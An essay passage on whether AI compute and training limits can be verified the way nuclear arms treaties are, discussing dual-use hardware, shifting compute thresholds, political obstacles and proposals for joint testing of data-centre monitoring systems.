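Civilian use complicates verification of both nuclear technology and AI, but the nuclear case is easier because reactor fuel usually needs enrichment or reprocessing in specialised plants before it can go into a bomb. An AI cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model on the same day. Daley compares this with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, partly because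 of this overlap and partly because of disputes over trade secrets and export controls.

Nuclear rules also go out of date slowly. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first weapon, and the physics behind that figure will not change. Compute limits have no comparable physical basis. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, then after three years a fixed limit would permit capabilities that originally required eight times the limit. Models can also gain abilities by using more compute for each answer, which requires no new training run that a monitor could detect.

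The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to counting AI systems like warheads. It is weaker against limits on hardware, because the institute itself describes the competition as one over inputs such as compute and chip factories, which inspectors can count. The effect of a limit on chips is uncertain for the reasons above, but checking whether a declared site holds the declared number of chips is ordinary inspection work.

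### Were the obstacles political?

Panda and McKeon accept that technology has limited nuclear verification, but they consider the main obstacles political. The first serious American–Soviet argument over disarmament supports this view. In 1946 the two sides disagreed less about the amount of inspection than about how controls should relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons. The preface to Krass's book says that disputes about verification "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all".

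Recent history supports the same conclusion. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, though satellites and sensors did not get worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, neither of which had much to do with the quality of inspections.

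Yet technology helped determine which agreements politicians could reach. The 1963 treaty covered only the tests that countries could detect from outside. Kennedy's science adviser rejected unmanned seismic stations as a substitute for inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. A verification method that reveals fewer secrets can make an agreement easier to sign, so improving the equipment also helps solve the political problem.

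Verification may also be a harder technical problem for AI than the nuclear record suggests. By the time New START expired, the United States and Russia had decades of practice with satellites, data exchanges and inspections that worked. Most of the equipment for checking AI data centres is unbuilt or untested, so a sudden improvement in relations between the United States and China would not by itself make a training limit verifiable.

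Technical work can start before the politics improve. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and even then the talks stalled in 1996 until Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggests that countries without frontier AI companies could play a role like Australia's, because they have no laboratories of their own to favour. Daley doubts that there is time to spend twenty years on AI monitoring, and proposes short rounds of joint testing in which companies, governments and independent scientists would measure what each monitoring system detects, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
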